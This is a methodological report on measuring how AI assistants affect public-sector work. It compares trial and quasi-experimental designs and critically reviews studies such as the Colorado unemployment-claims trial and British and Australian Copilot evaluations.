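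The effect of an assistant can also change as people get used to it. Enthusiasm for a new tool may raise performance for a few weeks and then fade, while beginners may get little from AI until they learn how to ask it questions and when to doubt its answers. A short trial can therefore overstate or understate the lasting effect. *Principles and Guidelines* advises measuring people's experience with AI before the draw, following them for long enough to see effects grow or decay, and checking for learning. An agency could check for these changes by reporting the gap between the groups for each month. If the gap is still growing when the trial ends, the average over the whole period understates what experienced users gain.

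By the time a trial's results are published, the model it tested may be out of date. The Sri Lankan officials are due to have access from September 2026 to September 2027, and the trial is scheduled to end in January 2028. Researchers can rerun an automated test on a new model overnight, but repeating a trial means recruiting people again. The UK guidance recommends stating exactly which model officials used and how, running quick evaluations after each change, and repeating the full evaluation at intervals. Old results keep some value. If a trial finds that staff ignore correct answers, a more accurate model may not solve that problem. An estimate of minutes saved is likely to go out of date much sooner.

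### Speed, fairness and emergencies

How long a trial takes depends mostly on the outcome it measures. The trial at Alibaba compared its two groups for 17 days, and the company gave the system to all its workers the day after. According to the UK guidance, some trials take only a few months. An agency can learn within weeks whether an assistant speeds up letters, but to learn whether appeals overturn fewer decisions, it has to wait for the appeals, as it would with any other evaluation method.

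The objection about fairness is stronger, because a trial withholds something that might help. But the agency often can't give everyone access at once. If it has 500 licences for 1,000 people, half will go without, and a draw gives everyone the same chance, unlike a manager choosing favourites. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends offering AI to the control group after the study, and a waiting list does this by design.

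Staff may agree to take part in a trial, but the families whose claims they handle usually have no say in whether their caseworker uses AI, and the tool may harm them. Michigan's fraud system, for example, falsely accused people. Before a trial starts, an agency should therefore get an ethics review and decide what level of harm would end the trial. If good evidence already shows that a tool prevents serious harm, withholding it for a trial would be wrong. Most AI tools in government have no such evidence yet, and giving one to everyone also exposes people to unknown effects, without a control group to help measure them.

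In an emergency, an agency can't leave systems exposed just to measure the effect of access, but if it can't help them all at once, it can help equally urgent ones in random order. Suppose attackers begin to exploit a flaw found in 200 government systems, and a team with a powerful AI model can check 20 systems a day. The team should start with the most critical, such as hospitals. If 100 of the others are equally urgent, it can check them in random order, and evaluators can later compare break-ins at systems checked early with break-ins at those still waiting. Randomizing the order doesn't lengthen the average wait. The agency has to decide beforehand how to randomize the order and which outcomes to measure, because nobody will have time during an attack. Such a trial is impossible if the emergency affects only one system.

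## What can be learned when access is not given at random?

Evaluators often arrive after an agency has decided who gets an AI tool, usually for reasons unrelated to research. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* lists several methods for this situation. Each method builds a comparison from people, offices or dates that were not selected at random, and depends on an assumption that the data cannot fully confirm.

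### Comparing two changes

Suppose 40 benefits offices get an AI assistant in January and 60 others do not. Over the next year, the share of decisions containing an error falls from 12% to 9% in the offices with access, and from 11% to 9.5% in the others. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first:

**effect of access = (after − before, with access) − (after − before, without access)**

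The difference between the two changes is (9 − 12) − (9.5 − 11), or −1.5 percentage points. Comparing each group with its own earlier error rate removes lasting differences between the groups, such as one group handling harder claims. Subtracting the change in the other offices removes the effect of anything that affected all offices equally, such as a simpler rule.

The result is the effect of access only if, without the assistant, the 40 offices would have improved by the same 1.5 points as the comparison group, from 12% to 10.5%. This is the parallel-trends assumption, which allows the groups to start at different levels.

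The estimate also depends on whether we assume that errors would have fallen by the same number of points or by the same proportion in both groups. If we assume the same proportion, the 40 offices would have reached 10.4%, and the effect shrinks slightly to −1.4 points. When groups start far apart, this choice can turn an apparent benefit into an apparent harm.

The assumption is about what would have happened without access, so nobody can test it directly, as *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) points out. Evaluators look at earlier years instead. If errors were already falling faster in the 40 offices, the assumption is hard to believe.

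Parallel lines in earlier years are reassuring but not conclusive. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that trends can be parallel until access begins and then separate for another reason, such as a training programme that starts in the same offices in the same month. The usual test can also miss a real difference in earlier trends, because it rejects parallel trends only when the evidence against them is strong. If the 40 offices had already been improving by half a point a year more than the comparison offices, that alone would account for a third of the estimated effect. The test would probably not detect this difference if error rates vary by a point from year to year.

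Passing the test for pre-trends by luck can increase the bias in the estimated effect of access, according to *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018). Offices that were steadily improving might look flat because their last year before access was unusually bad. The evaluator then measures later improvement from that bad year, which exaggerates the effect more than the steady improvement alone would.

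*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) reverses the burden of proof by requiring the evaluator to show that any earlier difference in trends was too small to matter. This is a better standard, but an agency with few offices or noisy records may be unable to meet it, and it still covers only the period before access was given.

The assumption is harder to defend when participants volunteer. In an invented example from the UK guidance, 300 of England's roughly 6,000 general practices sign up for an AI system that warns doctors when patients with a chronic lung disease are getting worse. The evaluators match about 13,000 patients in the pilot with similar patients elsewhere, using age, sex, severity of disease and features of the practice. They estimate that the system cuts flare-ups by 15% and hospital admissions by 10%. But they can match only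 on recorded traits. If practices volunteered because they had just hired a keen specialist nurse, the nurse might account for some of the improvement.

### The Change.org study

The clearest example of the method comes from Change.org, a petition site rather than a government. In 2023 the company introduced a tool that turns a short description of a cause into a draft petition. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got it on 2 October, eleven weeks before users in Australia. Access during those weeks depended on the company's schedule, so keen writers could not choose to get the tool early.

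Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 for *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. Their main comparison uses about 279,000 of them, covering 65 weeks before the company began testing the AI tool and the 11 weeks when only Australia lacked it. They left out the 26 weeks of testing because they did not know which users had the tool then.

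Access clearly changed how people wrote petitions. Median length rose by about 54 words, from a median of 110 before the tool. The vocabulary became more varied, but petitions also became more alike. Independent raters rated a sample of petitions written with access higher for quality and persuasiveness than a sample from before the tool.

The petitions did not attract more support. The share that received a comment within 30 days, the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 6.4-point fall to a 1.3-point rise. Relative to the earlier share of about 35%, that interval runs from a fall of almost a fifth to a rise of about 4%. This makes a large benefit unlikely but does not show that the effect was zero, although the paper's title might suggest that it was. The share reaching ten signatures fell by 5.3 points.

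Corpus and colleagues measured the effect of access because they could not reliably tell who had used AI. Detection software makes mistakes, and people could paste in text from other chatbots.

The study's own detector roughly measures how much access changed use. In the last full week before Australia got the tool, it flagged 68% of petitions in the countries with access and 28% in Australia. Dividing the effect of access by that 40-point gap, as in a randomised trial, gives an effect of about −6 points for petitions whose writers used AI because of the tool, with an interval from roughly −16 to 3. This calculation assumes that the detector's figures are accurate and that access affected comments only through use.

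The study's main weakness is its single comparison country. Trends were similar before the tool arrived, and the researchers found no effect when they assumed, as a placebo test, that it had arrived a year earlier. But Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, and any effect it had on petitions there would distort the estimate. When the researchers calculated the margin of error by country instead of by month, the interval for comments widened to between −8.3 and 3.3, and the fall in signatures was no longer statistically significant. They warn that four countries are too few for that calculation to be reliable.

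The researchers also followed 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who gained access to the tool between their first and second petitions, the odds of getting a comment fell by 25%. This adds little evidence about the effect of access, because the odds fell by 34% among people who had the tool both times.

For a government, the most useful finding may be that the link between how persuasive raters judged a petition to be and its chance of getting a comment largely disappeared after the tool arrived. Before then, more persuasive petitions were more likely to get one. An agency that judged an assistant by the quality of its letters, because good letters used to get results, could therefore be misled.

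### One state, or one date

When no single comparison is good enough, the synthetic control method combines several, using the weights that best reproduce past outcomes. Suppose one state gives its unemployment staff an AI assistant when its average wait is 30 days. No other state is much like it, but two states have waits of 20 and 40 days, and an equal mix of the two has matched its waits for years. A year later, those two states' waits are 18 and 36 days, so the predicted wait without the assistant is 27 days. If the state with the assistant has a wait of 25 days, the estimated effect is −2 days.

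The method suits one state or large agency that gets access before its peers. It fails if the mix of comparison states stops tracking that state for a reason other than the tool, such as a factory closure in one of the states, or if staff in the comparison states start using AI themselves. It also can't match a state whose waits are longer than everyone else's. Evaluators can check the estimate by repeating the analysis as if each of the other states had received the tool. If gaps of two days are common in those states, the estimate is weak evidence that the tool made a difference.

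Corpus and colleagues used the method to include New Zealand and India, whose earlier trends differed too much for the main analysis. The results were similar, which makes it less likely that something peculiar to Australia fully explains them.

A national tax office that gives every employee access on the same day has no comparison group. Its evaluators can use an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened. Suppose the average wait had been falling by 0.2 days a month for three years and stood at 30 days when access began. On that trend, it would have been 27.6 days a year later. If the actual wait is 26 days, the estimated effect is −1.6 days, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would give −4.

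This works only if the old trend would have continued and nothing else changed at the same time. In the petition data, for example, the share of successful petitions in the countries where the company was testing the tool started to rise slightly faster after testing began. An analyst with data from only those countries might have credited AI, but the same thing happened in Australia, which was not part of the test.

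Another change can obscure an AI tool's effect even if it happens on a different date. In another invented example in the UK guidance, a department overhauls its website and adds an AI chatbot two months later. Satisfaction rises more sharply after the chatbot arrives, so the evaluators conclude that the chatbot contributed more than the overhaul. They may be right, but visitors could also have needed two months to get used to the new site.

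### Cases on either side of a line

The UK guidance suggests that agencies build a cut-off into a roll-out so that evaluators can use it later. Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to check every claim worth $10,000 or more. A claim for $10,100 should be much like one for $9,900, but only the larger one gets the AI check. If 8% of decisions just below the cut-off contain errors and 6% of those just above it do, the drop of two percentage points estimates the effect of the AI check. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

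The comparison fails if people can choose which side of the $10,000 cutoff they fall on. A dishonest claimant who knows the rule might ask for $9,990, so an unusually large number of claims just below $10,000 would be a warning sign. The comparison also fails if another rule, such as review by a second official, starts at the same amount.

A threshold design suits an agency with many similar cases and a firm cut-off. It works less well for choosing offices, because few of them will be close to the cut-off. The result also applies only near the cut-off, so an agency that finds a benefit for claims around $10,000 still doesn't know whether the AI system helps with claims for $500.

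### When access ends

If an AI system helps, results should get worse when people lose it. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in April 2023, which let researchers compare software developers in Italy with those in countries where it remained available. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that the Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

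Researchers disagree about which developers were harmed by the ChatGPT ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 developers, found that the effect depended on experience. A later review, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), reports that the less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. But *Beyond Code* (2025) found that the ban cut novices' productivity by 15.2% and did not significantly change that of more experienced developers. The novices had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. The studies may have defined beginners or counted output differently, but either way, the ban did not settle whether ChatGPT helps beginners.

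Some developers also got around the ban with virtual private networks, and setting these up would itself have slowed their work. The early fall in output may therefore be partly due to this disruption.

Outages are shorter but happen more often. *AIDA* (2026) compiled a registry of them and studied people who run automated cryptocurrency trading programs. On the day of an eight-hour AI disruption, the number of operators releasing a new program fell to 67% of its usual level. By the third day after the disruption, it was 23% above normal, so operators had postponed some of the work. The net loss over the four days was about 15%.

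An outage can also disrupt services other than the AI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) notes that the failure at the internet company Cloudflare that disrupted ChatGPT in November 2025 also affected other services around the world. *AIDA* still found the decline after accounting for cloud failures on the same day.

The withdrawals of 2026 look like promising cases because American officials lost access for political reasons, not because the tools had worked poorly. After President Trump's order in February to stop using Anthropic's products, the Department of Health and Human Services disabled Claude, which it had given to all its staff only in December, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. An evaluator could compare changes in the department's work with changes at a similar agency that never had Claude.

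Substitutes would weaken that comparison. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reported that roughly 100 Treasury engineers moved to products from OpenAI and Google, and that the State Department's chatbot already ran on several models. Suppose Claude saved an engineer three hours a week and the replacement saves two and a half. The engineer would lose half an hour a week, and an evaluator who overlooked the replacement would conclude that AI barely helps. Two NASA chatbots had no clear replacement, but one was a pilot and the other was still being planned, so few people could have depended on them.

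It is also unclear when access ended, because agencies had up to six months to comply and moved at different speeds. In August a district judge ruled the government's measures unlawful, as FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reported. In September an appeals court upheld the Defense Department's own exclusion of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Evaluators would need each office's record of when its staff actually lost access.

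The interruption in June has a clearer starting date but left no unaffected customers to compare against, because Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The effect on cyber defence would be especially hard to interpret. Attackers lost the models along with defenders, and news of the danger may have led agencies to tighten security, so break-ins could have fallen even if the models had been helping defenders.

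Losing a tool is also different from never having had it. Staff may keep the templates they made with AI, which hides part of the benefit, or they may have lost skills while relying on it, which exaggerates the benefit. A withdrawal most directly shows the effect of taking access away from people who are used to it.

### When citizens use AI too

Caseloads are changing for reasons unrelated to officials' access to AI. Citizens can use chatbots to write applications, complaints and appeals, which may bring agencies more work and longer documents. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or another credible source linked a change in demand to AI. Officials made the link in 58 of them. Caseloads at some German social courts rose by 55% in 2025, and the courts attributed most of the rise to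 AI-generated claims. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused these increases. They included only cases that someone had already blamed on AI, and demand for some of the services began rising before ChatGPT existed. Still, an evaluator can't safely assume that an old caseload trend would have continued into 2026.

Suppose an assistant cuts the time staff need for each claim from 60 minutes to 54, while the number of claims rises from 100 a day to 120. The daily workload grows from 100 hours to 108, and waits get longer. An evaluator using an interrupted time series would attribute the longer waits to the assistant, although the workload would have been 120 hours without it.

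Comparison offices help only if their claimants take up AI at the same rate as claimants at the offices that get AI. An agency's reason for adopting AI can make this unlikely. In 21 of the 84 cases, governments introduced AI tools in response to the surge. If the offices with the fastest-growing caseloads get AI first, their trends will differ from those of other offices before officials start using the tool, and it will look worse than it is.

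Evaluators should therefore record the number and length of applications and how quickly staff process them. But they should be careful about adjusting for these figures, because if an agency's own chatbot makes applying easier, the extra applications are one of the effects of access.

### Which designs need the least faith

A randomised trial needs fewer assumptions than any of these designs. The table ranks them, starting with the one whose assumptions are usually easiest to defend, but the order can change in a particular case. A threshold design is weaker than a good difference-in-differences study if claimants can manipulate which side of the threshold they fall on, and a withdrawal design ranks last if it has no comparison group.

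| Rank | Design | What has to be true | What would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threshold | Cases just above and below the line differ only in access | Cases pile up on one side |
| 2 | Difference-in-differences, with timing unrelated to results | Both groups would have changed by the same amount | The groups were already diverging |
| 3 | Synthetic control | The weighted mix would have kept tracking the place with access | Similar gaps appear in places without access |
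| 4 | Difference-in-differences with volunteers | Volunteers would have changed like the others, despite choosing to join | Volunteers joined after an unusually bad year |
| 5 | Withdrawal, with a comparison group | Trends would have matched, and staff neither switched to other AI nor kept its benefits | Logs show a move to another model |
| 6 | Interrupted time series | The old trend would have continued, and nothing else changed | Services without AI changed at the same time |

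## What have studies of officials with AI access found?

Officials who get an AI assistant usually like it, and most say it saves them time. Most of the government evaluations below collected only these self-reports. Researchers in Colorado also measured the work itself. All eight officials in their trial called the tool useful, but it saved them an average of only four seconds a draft.

### Unemployment claims in Colorado

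When someone who quit a job claims unemployment benefits in Colorado, an adjudicator has to find out why they left. The adjudicator reads the claimant's and the employer's accounts and, if they conflict or leave something out, sends follow-up questions to one or both. Many adjudicators keep their own bank of questions in a spreadsheet, copy one into the case system and edit it to fit the case.

Magesh and colleagues built a tool for this step with the state's labour department and the US Department of Labor. The tool first suggests topics to ask about, such as an accusation that the claimant fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chooses among them, adds instructions if necessary, and gets a list of draft questions to edit, delete or add to. The agencies required all claims data to stay inside the state's secure system, so the researchers could not use a leading commercial model hosted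 elsewhere. They used the smallest version of Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024 for anyone to download, and trained it on 46,000 examples based on questions that the department's most experienced adjudicators had sent.

The trial used 200 old claims from people who had quit, none of which the eight adjudicators had handled before. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two working with the tool and two without it. Each adjudicator handled ten claims a week and used the tool every other week, with the starting condition chosen at random. Adjudicators differ so much that comparing four who had the tool with four who didn't would have revealed little.

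The eight produced 788 drafts instead of the full 800 because one of them was promoted partway through. Six of the department's quality reviewers and senior managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing whether a person, the model or both had written them. For each pair, they decided which draft would be better to send to a real recipient.

The four-second saving has a p-value of 0.8, meaning a tool with no effect would produce a gap at least that large about 80% of the time. It also implies a margin of error of very roughly 40 seconds either way, so a saving of several minutes per draft is unlikely. Reviewers showed no clear preference between drafts written with and without the tool (p = 0.37).

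Adjudicators asked follow-up questions on 87% of claims with or without the tool. When they did, their drafts contained an average of 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it (p = 0.002). Each extra question means more work for a claimant or an employer, and the reviewers did not clearly prefer the longer lists.

The tool sped up some claims that were already quick, such as those where the adjudicator only needed to confirm that there was nothing to ask. On complicated claims, adjudicators spent the time they saved on editing. They sent the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time and almost never discarded it. Magesh and colleagues see no sign that adjudicators trusted the model too much or too little. But this study, unlike the experiment with nonprofit caseworkers described earlier, did not include deliberately wrong suggestions, so frequent editing does not prove that adjudicators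 would have caught a serious mistake.

A staff survey would have given a much more favorable result. Six of the eight staff said they would use the tool regularly, and the other two said they would use it sometimes. But only half thought it saved time, so even the survey result depended on the question.

### How a comparison with past work misled

Reviewers compared the model's unedited drafts with the questions the department had originally sent on the same claims. They preferred the model's drafts in 54% of comparisons and the originals in 31%. If the department had skipped the weeks without AI and relied on this comparison, the result would have looked like a good reason to buy the tool.

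But the reviewers also preferred the drafts that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial, choosing them over the originals in 56% of comparisons and the originals in 26%. Something other than AI had improved the drafts, and anyone who compared the AI-assisted drafts only with past work would have attributed that improvement to the model.

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations, but the trial's results can't show which of them apply. The participants may have been better than the average adjudicator, since the department chose them partly for their interest and availability. They also worked in unusually good conditions, with no backlog and with the facts of each claim on one screen. Finally, they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (a Hawthorne effect).

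If adjudicators normally write worse questions because they are rushed, the tool might help more in a real office than it did in the trial. Magesh and colleagues think this is likely, especially when a recession brings a surge in claims and many new staff, but it is still a guess. A rushed adjudicator might also skip editing the model's drafts, and reviewers clearly preferred the edited ones.

Some of the paper's claims are stronger than its results support. It says the model "significantly outperformed" past work, but that result comes from 90 comparisons and has a p-value of 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05. It also suggests that the model alone performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, although reviewers favoured adjudicators alone over the model alone.

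The most encouraging results came from two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions on average when they had it, and reviewers strongly preferred their AI-assisted drafts (p < 0.001, from 96 comparisons). Their drafts were clearly worse than their colleagues' without AI, but the gap disappeared when they used it. If that held up, claimants' results would depend less on which adjudicator they got.

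However, two people is a very small sample, and the researchers selected them based on their answers about the tool. Anyone the tool happened to help would be more likely to say so. Magesh and colleagues suggest that AI may help less experienced staff most, but they did not group people by experience. A trial with newly hired adjudicators would test this much better.

The trial used old cases and nobody sent the new questions, so it could not measure whether better questions lead to fewer rounds of correspondence, faster decisions or fewer appeals. Blind reviewers' judgments are a reasonable substitute for those outcomes, but good questionnaires could stop predicting good decisions once AI helps to write them, just as persuasive petitions on Change.org stopped predicting support. Adjudicators may also have carried ideas from their weeks with the tool into their weeks without it, which would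 make its benefit look smaller.

A newer model might write drafts that need less editing, but the warning about past work is based on drafts that people wrote without AI. Magesh and colleagues add that the vendor demonstrations they saw during the project were almost entirely about speed, with little about the quality of decisions.

### Copilot in the British civil service

Britain has tested AI on far more officials, but with weaker methods. Between September and December 2024, the Government Digital Service ran a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 20,000 staff in 12 departments and agencies. Copilot puts a chatbot inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and that 82% would not want to go back to working without it.

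Twenty-six minutes a day is about 6% of a 37-hour week. But the figure comes from users' own estimates, which have the weaknesses already described, and the trial had no formal comparison group.

Savings also varied widely between jobs around the average of 26 minutes a day. In Microsoft's *AI Data Drop*, which summarises the same trial, people in the six job types with the largest savings reported at least 30 minutes a day, while tax workers reported 11. Programmers, who use different tools, may gain more. *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) reported that figure from a separate trial of coding assistants with more than 1,000 technical staff. The official report, *AI coding assistant trial*, noted that very little earlier research on such tools had been done in the public sector. A benefits agency that applied the programmers' 56 minutes,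 or even the general 26, to its own caseworkers could easily overestimate the time they would save.

### The trade department's diaries

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences that the department issued for the last three months of 2024. Volunteers took about 70% of them, and the department gave the rest to randomly selected staff so that the users would better represent its workforce.

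The evaluators asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week and record each use of Copilot, how long the task took, and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators sensibly counted the time as a loss if someone did not use what Copilot produced, or did a task only because they had Copilot. Ten minutes spent making a picture that nobody had needed before would count as a loss of ten minutes, whereas a simpler survey might have recorded a saving.

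The evaluators found that Copilot saved a little time on most kinds of task, and the most on written work. Scheduling and generating images took longer with Copilot, but 72% of the staff who returned diaries were satisfied or very satisfied with it. Only about 30% of licence holders used Copilot on a typical working day, and the average was just over one action per person.

The evaluation found no evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* led with that result. The department did not measure how much work its teams completed, so it had little chance of detecting a gain, and the result does not show that productivity stayed flat. Part of its evidence came from six colleagues without licences, who had noticed no improvement. The evaluators also watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without it, and a second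 analyst marked the results blind, but eleven people are too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

The department chose roughly 300 people by lot to receive licences, so it could have run a randomised trial with little extra work. It could have drawn another 300 people at the same time, left them without a licence, and asked both groups the same questions about their week.

It did compare the random recipients with the volunteers and found no significant difference in satisfaction. This offers limited reassurance, because few random recipients returned diaries. They accounted for only 18% of the 300 usable diaries, or about 54, which is fewer than one for every five licences given out at random. Volunteers returned about one for every three. Random recipients who disliked Copilot, or never opened it, may not have replied.

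### The work and pensions department's comparison group

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) criticises the earlier government studies for having no comparison group, and includes one. The department issued 3,549 licences between October 2024 and March 2025 to head-office staff who volunteered or were nominated by colleagues. It then surveyed users and a sample of non-users in similar grades and business areas; 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users responded. Jobcentre staff, who deal with claimants in person, did not take part.

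Both groups reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. Before any adjustment, the estimated saving for users was 10 minutes a day. Adjusting for grade, age, type of job and health hardly changed it. When the analysts also adjusted for interest in AI, the estimate rose to 19 minutes (95% interval 17 to 22), which became the headline result.

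The department suggests that people who are keen on AI spend longer on such tasks anyway, perhaps because they enjoy experimenting or polish their emails more, so the raw comparison would hide part of the time Copilot saves. That could be right, but staff described their original interest in Copilot only after months of using it, and a good experience may have affected how they remembered it. The estimate also nearly doubled when analysts adjusted for one more characteristic, so it could change again if they were able to adjust for workload or motivation. The narrow interval does not account for that uncertainty.

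A bigger problem is that the 19 minutes is an average per task, although the evaluation describes it as the daily saving "across 8 routine tasks", which sounds like a total. The separate estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 to 26 minutes and add up to 155 minutes. On these figures, someone who did all eight tasks every day would save more than two and a half hours, yet only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them even one hour. The gaps between users and non-users must therefore partly reflect something other than Copilot, such as different jobs or different ways of filling in the survey.

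The department's estimates for individual tasks are also not what one would expect if they mainly reflected Copilot's effect. It estimated a daily saving of 19 minutes on scheduling meetings, the task that took longer with Copilot at the trade department, although the trade department's result is also shaky because its diaries contained only 14 examples of scheduling. The smallest saving, 9 minutes, was for transcribing or summarising meetings, one of Copilot's most common uses. People without Copilot may not write up their meetings at all, which could explain the small saving.

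Users were also more satisfied with their jobs than non-users, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, and rated the quality of their own work 0.49 points higher. The analysts had chosen their main tests in advance and used a strict threshold for significance, which makes it unlikely that they picked out favourable results. These precautions don't correct for bias if cheerful or ambitious people were more likely to volunteer. Users also had a reason to give favourable ratings, since 77% were extremely interested in keeping their licences after March.

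### The tax authority's random draw

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, chose users more fairly by allocating 3,000 licences at random across its job roles, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. After HMRC adjusted for uneven use and for the kinds of people who answer surveys, the time participants reported saving was 2–3% of their working week, or about an hour. That is less than half of the 26 minutes a day in the cross-government trial, and close to the 11 minutes a day that tax workers reported there.

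Random allocation makes the reported hour saved more typical of HMRC's staff than an average among enthusiasts would be. The hour is still not a measured effect, because only staff with a licence can say how much time the licence saved them. To take full advantage of the random allocation, HMRC would have to compare staff with and without licences on an outcome that exists for both groups, such as the number of letters answered or the share of tax decisions that a reviewer later corrected.

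Horton (2025) reported in *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* that HMRC was starting with 32,000 licences and planned to reach 50,000 in 2026, after a pilot that projected savings of two million hours a year. That is 40 hours a year for each of 50,000 people, or a little under an hour per working week. HMRC could still check this projection if some offices got their licences months before others for reasons unrelated to their workload.

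The Department for Business and Trade has since evaluated another system, a chatbot that its own staff built. Its *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) appeared in September 2026, a year and a half after the trial ended. A merged ministry had replaced the department in July. Findings published this late can still improve the next evaluation, but they come too late for most decisions about the tool.

### Australia's experience with harder tasks

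The Australian government's Copilot trial covered about 5,765 licences in 56 agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Methodological limitations* acknowledges that the trial relied on participants to estimate their own gains, as most of the British evaluations did. The agency, which coordinated the trial, checked the productivity figures against other evaluations and outside research where it could. Such comparisons can show whether a result is unusual, but if the other studies also rely on self-reports, they may all be wrong in the same direction.

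The Australian Treasury ran its own evaluation as part of that trial. *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* found that almost everyone used Copilot at some point, but only 22% used it at least four or five times a week. Almost two-thirds of users found it appropriate and beneficial for basic administrative work. Its value for more complex work was limited, partly because of the software and partly because of the Treasury's privacy and security restrictions.

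Those restrictions make the model harder to judge. An official who can't let the assistant search confidential files has less access than a colleague elsewhere with the same licence. The Digital Transformation Agency reported that agencies disabled different features and used different versions of the product because Microsoft updated it so often. An average over 56 agencies therefore mixes many kinds of access. Evaluators would learn more if they recorded which features each agency had switched on and reported the results separately.

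### Earlier experiments that followed real cases

None of these evaluations measured what happened to the people the officials serve. Earlier field experiments did, but they tested predictive scores rather than general-purpose AI, which can draft letters and answer questions. A predictive score is a number that a model calculates from past cases, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date.

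The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills studied American child-protection workers, who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The workers saw a score for the child's risk on a random selection of reports. Hospital visits for injuries fell by roughly 30% among children whose reports came with a score. The workers did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. The score may have helped by summarising a family's history, which left workers freer to concentrate on the details of the allegation.

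Kosuke Imai and co-authors studied a Wisconsin judge who decided whether to release people before trial. The judge saw a risk score in a random half of cases, and the score changed the judge's decisions little overall. Later work on the same experiment found that the score did not make the judge's bail decisions significantly more accurate. The experiment involved only one judge, so it is weak evidence about judges who might trust a score more or less.

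An agency can't tell from these experiments whether a chatbot will help its caseworkers, because a chatbot's answer depends on what the official thinks to ask, while a score is the same for everyone who opens the case. But the agency could copy the method. In both experiments, the researchers randomised by case and then checked the outcomes in routine records, such as hospital or court files. The Swiss refugee trial mentioned at the start measured employment in a similar way and found that a matching tool raised the share of refugees in work.

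### Trials without results yet

The Sri Lankan trial described earlier involves middle-ranking and senior officials who draft or review policy documents. Its AI system answers questions using a library of government papers and evaluations by development organisations, and cites the source of each finding.

de Silva and her co-investigators will mainly measure attitudes to evidence and to AI, with a questionnaire of 28 items. A single survey question will cover whether officials use evidence in practice. These answers could improve simply because the officials have spent a year with a tool that promotes evidence. A secondary measure is more informative. The researchers plan to examine actual policy documents and score how far they draw on research, which shows what officials did as well as what they think. Even then, a brief that cites more studies need not lead to a better policy.

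The trial assigns individuals rather than offices, so officials with access could pass what they find to colleagues in the comparison group. About 30 more officials will volunteer for access and training, and the team will evaluate them separately.

Leigh and Wong (2024) planned a smaller Australian experiment, *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, in which 10 to 20 public servants would each do four invented tasks of up to 30 minutes. They would do two tasks with AI and two without it, assigned at random, and senior public servants outside the study would mark the answers. The trial was due to finish in October 2024, but its registry entry lists no results. Unlike most of the larger evaluations, its design doesn't rely on self-reports, but with so few people it could reliably detect only a large difference in quality.

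The table compares these studies. The last column gives the age of the AI system because most of the completed trials tested software from 2024 or early 2025.

| Setting | Design | Comparison group | Outcome | Result | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado unemployment claims | Randomised, alternating by week | The same eight adjudicators without the tool | Drafting time, and quality in blind review | 4 seconds faster (p = 0.8), no clear gain in quality (p = 0.37) | Small Llama 3 model, released April 2024 |
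| 12 British departments and agencies | User survey | None | Self-reported time saved | 26 minutes a day | Copilot, late 2024 |
| British trade department | Diaries, interviews and a few observed tasks | None for the diaries | Self-reported time and satisfaction | Small savings on most tasks, no evidence of higher productivity | Copilot, late 2024 |
| British work and pensions department | Survey with statistical adjustment | 2,535 non-users | Self-reported time on eight tasks | 10 minutes before adjustment, 19 after | Copilot, early 2025 |
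| British tax authority | Licences allocated at random | None for the time estimate | Self-reported time saved | About an hour a week | Copilot, version unclear |
| Australian Treasury | Internal evaluation | None reported | Reported use and usefulness | Helpful for basic tasks, limited for complex ones | Copilot, 2024 |
| American child protection | Randomised by report | Reports without a score | Child injuries | Roughly 30% fewer hospital visits | Predictive score, not general-purpose AI |
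| Wisconsin pretrial release | Randomised by case | Cases without a score | The judge's decisions and defendants' later conduct | Little overall change in decisions | Predictive score, not general-purpose AI |
| Sri Lankan policy officials | Randomised by person | 30 officials without access | Attitudes, and evidence in policy documents | Trial ends in January 2028 | Research-search system, from September 2026 |

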